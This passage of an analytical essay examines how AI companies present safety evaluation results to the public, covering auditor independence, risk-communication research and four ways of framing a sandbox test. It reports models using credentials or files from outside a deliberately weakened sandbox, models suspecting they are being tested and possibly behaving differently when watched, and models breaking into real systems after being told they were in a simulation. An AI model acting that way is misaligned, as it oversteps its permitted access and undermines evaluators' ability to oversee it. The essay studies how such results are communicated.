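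The public may not see these evaluators as independent. Sceptical readers value them partly because they are separate from the company, and people who work in its offices with employee-like access may seem too close to it. The 43% in Anthropic's survey who trusted "independent experts" may also have had someone else in mind, such as a professor. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Americans have a worse opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general.

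Americans don't agree on who should oversee AI either. When Just Capital offered a list of possible monitors, only 23% of respondents chose the most popular option, a federal agency like the one that approves medicines. Another 18% chose an industry coalition, which came second, and 20% were not sure. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, gave 2,000 American adults six options for managing the most powerful systems, including the US government, a private company and no oversight at all. People preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, though they also thought it very important for the United States to lead in AI. A non-profit working by agreement with one company differs from both of these arrangements.

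### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. They also agreed to form internal safety teams.

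This extends outside checks to companies that had not announced evaluators of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI have. But a company that hires its auditor can usually replace it, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections such as making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop around for an easy auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between jobs at auditors and jobs at the companies they audit. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

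The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no agreed standard to apply at first, and until there is one, "audited" could mean something different at each of the six companies.

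## Whether the form of the information matters

The same test result can read very differently depending on its framing, meaning the wording, comparisons and emphasis used to present it. Better framing might help lay readers understand what a test found and change how risky they think AI is, but it doesn't always do both. When it does, readers may become more worried, as might happen when someone finally understands the results of a company's hacking tests. Most research on how information about AI is presented has measured understanding or trust, and hardly any has measured perceived risk.

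### Writing for a decision

The best-known method for writing about risk starts with what readers need to know. Baruch Fischhoff, Granger Morgan and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and named it after mental models, people's own ideas of how something works. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) describes the steps. One of its examples is radon, a natural radioactive gas that can build up in houses.

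The writers first map what experts know. They ask members of the audience what choices they face, ask scientists what bears on those choices, and draw the answers as a diagram of factors joined by arrows. In a diagram for radon, an arrow might run from the gas level in a house to the chance of lung cancer. Next they interview lay people with open questions to learn how they think about the subject. They compare the interviews with the diagram to find gaps that could lead someone to a bad decision. In the radon interviews, people thought the gas would contaminate a house for years, as toxic waste does, although homeowners can readily fix the problem. Anyone who believes this has little reason to test for radon. The writers then draft a text that fills such gaps and ask people from the audience to say whatever comes to mind as they read it. Wherever readers misunderstand something, or look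 for something that isn't there, the writers revise the text and test it again.

Sometimes the experts are the ones who lack information. In Kenya, food safety specialists did not understand why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for slaughtered poultry. Interviews showed that shoppers were afraid of the disinfectant.

The method has a good reputation but little evidence behind it. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of research up to February 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the method. Only 12 tested the finished message, and only five of those reported randomly assigning readers. Eleven of the 12 measured knowledge, and most found that it improved. But the researchers often wrote both the message and the quiz, which gives their message an advantage.

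Attitudes changed less reliably. Three of the studies measured them, and in two, on nuclear power in space and on contraception, the effect of the new message did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary one. The third found that a comic book about carbon monoxide changed attitudes in a Mexican town, but that study had no control group. One trial also found a change in behaviour that a test of knowledge would have missed. Young women who watched a video about sexually transmitted disease learned no more than those who received a book or brochure, but they were half as likely to be diagnosed with such a disease later.

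The method used in these studies changes which facts readers get as well as how they get them, so the studies don't test form alone. The method could still be useful to an AI company. To help an accountant decide whether to let a model work unsupervised on clients' files, the company could interview accountants about what they think could go wrong. It could then pick out the few test results that bear on the decision, such as how often the model follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page. The method suits catastrophic risk less well, because writers cannot map what experts know when the experts disagree about the basic danger.

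### Short and long versions

*Impact Assessment Card* is the closest test of whether form matters for AI. It compared a short card with a full report that contained much the same information. Its 235 participants included software developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each person wrote two emails, one using a card and one using a report. One email was about a supermarket checkout that recognises faces, and the other was about a car park camera that reads number plates. Members of the public wrote to the supermarket, either to thank it for the system or to ask it to remove the system, and gave their reasons.

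Two of the researchers graded the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. The public's emails averaged 2.92 with the card and 1.91 with the report. The standard deviation was about 1.11, so

d = (2.92 − 1.91) / 1.11 ≈ 0.9

This effect is very large for research on messages. People also finished about a minute sooner with the card, and 70% of the public preferred it.

The graders gave marks for mentioning risks and safeguards, which the card set out under clear headings, so some people may have scored well by copying from it. Even so, the result is good evidence that a shorter layout helps people find and use information about an AI system. Some participants were uneasy about the card's brevity, and one developer suspected there was "something missing in the big picture". In an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, which the paper cites, non-experts understood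 a short model card better than a long one but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading it.

More detail can lower trust too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to read news articles that AI had helped to write. Everyone first read articles with no notice of the AI's role. Half then read articles with a one-line notice, and the other half read articles with a paragraph on what the AI had done, how human editors had checked the work and where to report errors.

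The paragraph-long notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.9 out of 15 with no notice to 9.2, but did not affect trust in political ones. The one-line notice did not clearly change trust in either. When asked whether they would subscribe to the news outlet, readers said yes 50% of the time with no notice, 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with the detailed notice, although the last drop fell just short of statistical significance. Yet about two-thirds of readers said they preferred the detailed notice. Most of those who preferred one line wanted a way to open a longer version.

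The study is small, and it concerns who wrote an article, not whether an AI model is safe. The paragraph also contained different information from the single line, so length may not explain the result. The most useful finding for system cards may be accidental. Prajod and colleagues put the notice at the top of the page and told participants to read it, but had to exclude six of the 40 because they missed or ignored it in at least one session.

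### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

A company that admits uncertainty can give a numerical range or say in words that a figure is uncertain. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared the two in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, some participants read only that about 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined effects (d), compared with no mention of uncertainty.

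| Outcome | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust very little. The statement in words reduced it considerably more, perhaps because readers could not tell how wrong the number might be. When the researchers added only the word "estimated", people did not notice any uncertainty. The researchers also tested a range in a real article on the BBC News website. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions about it, trust in the unemployment rate and in the statisticians was about the same with the range as without it.

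The finding has held up in a larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both.

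Anthropic tends to state its most important conclusions in vague words rather than numbers. In its September card, it wrote of its conclusion on biological weapons, "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty". In the August risk report, it argued that severe hidden misalignment was "very unlikely", partly on the basis of narrower claims it called "somewhat unlikely". A number would be clearer, but only if Anthropic has real grounds for one. An invented range would be worse than an honest statement of uncertainty.

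People may not learn much from a range either. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. Without context, people seem to notice that there is a range without understanding what its width means.

### Themes and alternatives

Campaigners have tested which subjects get people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans messages about the risks of AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last.

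This suggests that a company that writes mainly about catastrophe is not writing about what its readers find most compelling. But the ranking doesn't show that the messages about jobs changed anyone's view of the risk, because the researchers did not measure that. A forced ranking also puts some messages last even if people find all of them persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could greatly lower its average. Without a single line about an AI therapist, the average for mental health would have been about zero instead of well below it.

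The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows how much people's answers can depend on the alternative offered. Support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, although these versions described somewhat different policies. The questions on data centres are easier to compare because they described the ban in the same words. When the alternative was to allow local data centres with no AI rules, 57% of voters chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI varied even more, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards.

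Voters faced different choices each time, so they were not being fickle. They were also giving opinions about policy, not estimating risk. But people may judge a test result in the same way, by comparing it with whatever the company presents alongside it.

### One test result, written four ways

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Here are four ways to report that result. Nobody has tested them on readers, so the last column gives reasoned expectations.

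| Version | Wording | What it invites readers to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rate | Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios. | This is rare, or alarmingly common, depending on what they expected |
| Comparison | Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. | Anthropic has nearly solved the problem |
| Frequency | Mythos 5.2 did this in about 31 of every 1,000 scenarios. | This happens regularly |
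| With caveat | Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, but it often suspects that it is being tested. | The model behaves well when watched, so the real figure is higher |

The comparison is the most likely to reassure people too much. It is accurate, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% is a real improvement. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, had already scored 3.3%, and the new model looks no better beside it. Neither comparison includes Mythos 5.1, which 5.2 replaced. The trade press used the more flattering comparison, as in the headline *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Even that headline could worry readers who didn't know that models escape from sandboxes.

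The frequency version is probably the easiest to understand. *Impact Assessment Card* cites research in which people who struggle with numbers understood risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". But people may forget what the 1,000 refers to. Someone who uses Claude 40 times a day might multiply 40 by 0.031 and conclude that it breaks its limits about once a day, even though the 3.1% comes from a weakened sandbox and is not a rate for ordinary use. The bare rate can mislead people in the same way.

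The caveat is important, but it could mislead people about the direction of the error. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Claude models, for example, broke into real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. As cheema complained, Anthropic gave little indication of whether better or worse behavior is more likely.

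"Often" is also vague. The figure was 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures measure different things, and neither comes from the sandbox test.

Anthropic could also add a range, since ranges cost little trust. If it had run 1,000 scenarios, the margin of error would be

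1.96 × √(0.031 × 0.969 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points, which gives a range of 2.0% to 4.2%. This would help people see that 3.1% and 3.3% are practically the same. But it covers only the luck of which scenarios Anthropic happened to run. It leaves out the possibility that the model acts differently outside tests, which may matter much more, so a narrow range could make the result look more solid than it is. The experiments on ranges do not settle how readers would react to doubts about the test itself.

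A fuller version might read as follows:

*Anthropic weakened a test environment on purpose to see whether its models would reach outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in about 31 of every 1,000 scenarios, Opus 5.5 in about 33 and the older Mythos 5 in about 390. Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, and Anthropic has not estimated how this affects the result. These figures are not rates for everyday use.*

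This version is longer than the others but still takes less than half a minute to read. It would probably reassure people less than the comparison with Mythos 5 on its own and alarm them less than the caveat on its own. To find out, a company would have to ask lay people to read it aloud and explain what they think it means.

The text around a test result may matter as much as the result's wording. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model's speed, coding and work on black hole physics before it discusses safety. If people judge risk partly from a general good or bad feeling, this order could lower the risk they perceive before they read any test results.

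### What framing can do for a distrusted source

Clear writing helps people understand a claim but gives them little reason to believe it. Van der Bles and colleagues found in an experiment on British migration figures that people who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants behind them less than other people did. How the uncertainty was presented affected both groups similarly. This suggests that framing still affects sceptics but does not make up for their lower initial trust.

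Even that may be too hopeful for AI companies. The BBC readers gave the official statisticians an average of 5.28 out of 7 for trustworthiness, while few Americans trust AI companies. Good wording does not remove the suspicion that a company would have published a reassuring result whatever the truth was. Framing may matter more for bad news, which people have less reason to doubt. A plain summary of an embarrassing result could therefore worry readers more than the same result on page 60 of a system card, and they would be right to take it seriously.

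### Where framing becomes manipulation

A company cannot avoid framing, since even the bare 3.1% leaves out comparisons that some readers would want. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff judge framing by its purpose, and think risk communication should inform decisions, not manipulate them. Outsiders can't easily see a company's purpose, but it affects which draft the company keeps after testing. A company that wants to inform people keeps the draft they understand best, while one that wants to calm them keeps the draft that worries them least, which may be the one that includes the comparison to Mythos 5 but doesn't mention Opus 5.5. That draft would be true, but a reader who later saw the missing figure could fairly feel tricked.

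Colour can have a similar effect. *Impact Assessment Card* cites evidence that red makes people think a risk is greater. On the card, red marks only those uses of AI that European law classes as unacceptable, so the colour is tied to a public standard. If a company chose a soothing blue for its own verdict without such a standard, the colour would influence readers without informing them.

People who want the public to worry more face the same temptation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to build support for rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe, by talking about jobs and children. That is fair if the rules would also address those concerns, and they state the strategy openly in their paper. Their advice on vivid stories, such as those of teenagers who died by suicide after talking to chatbots, is harder to defend. They acknowledge that such stories can make people think a harm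 is more common than it is, and recommend them to raise public concern "regardless of how common they may be". A parent who reads one may worry more about a real danger but judge its likelihood less accurately.
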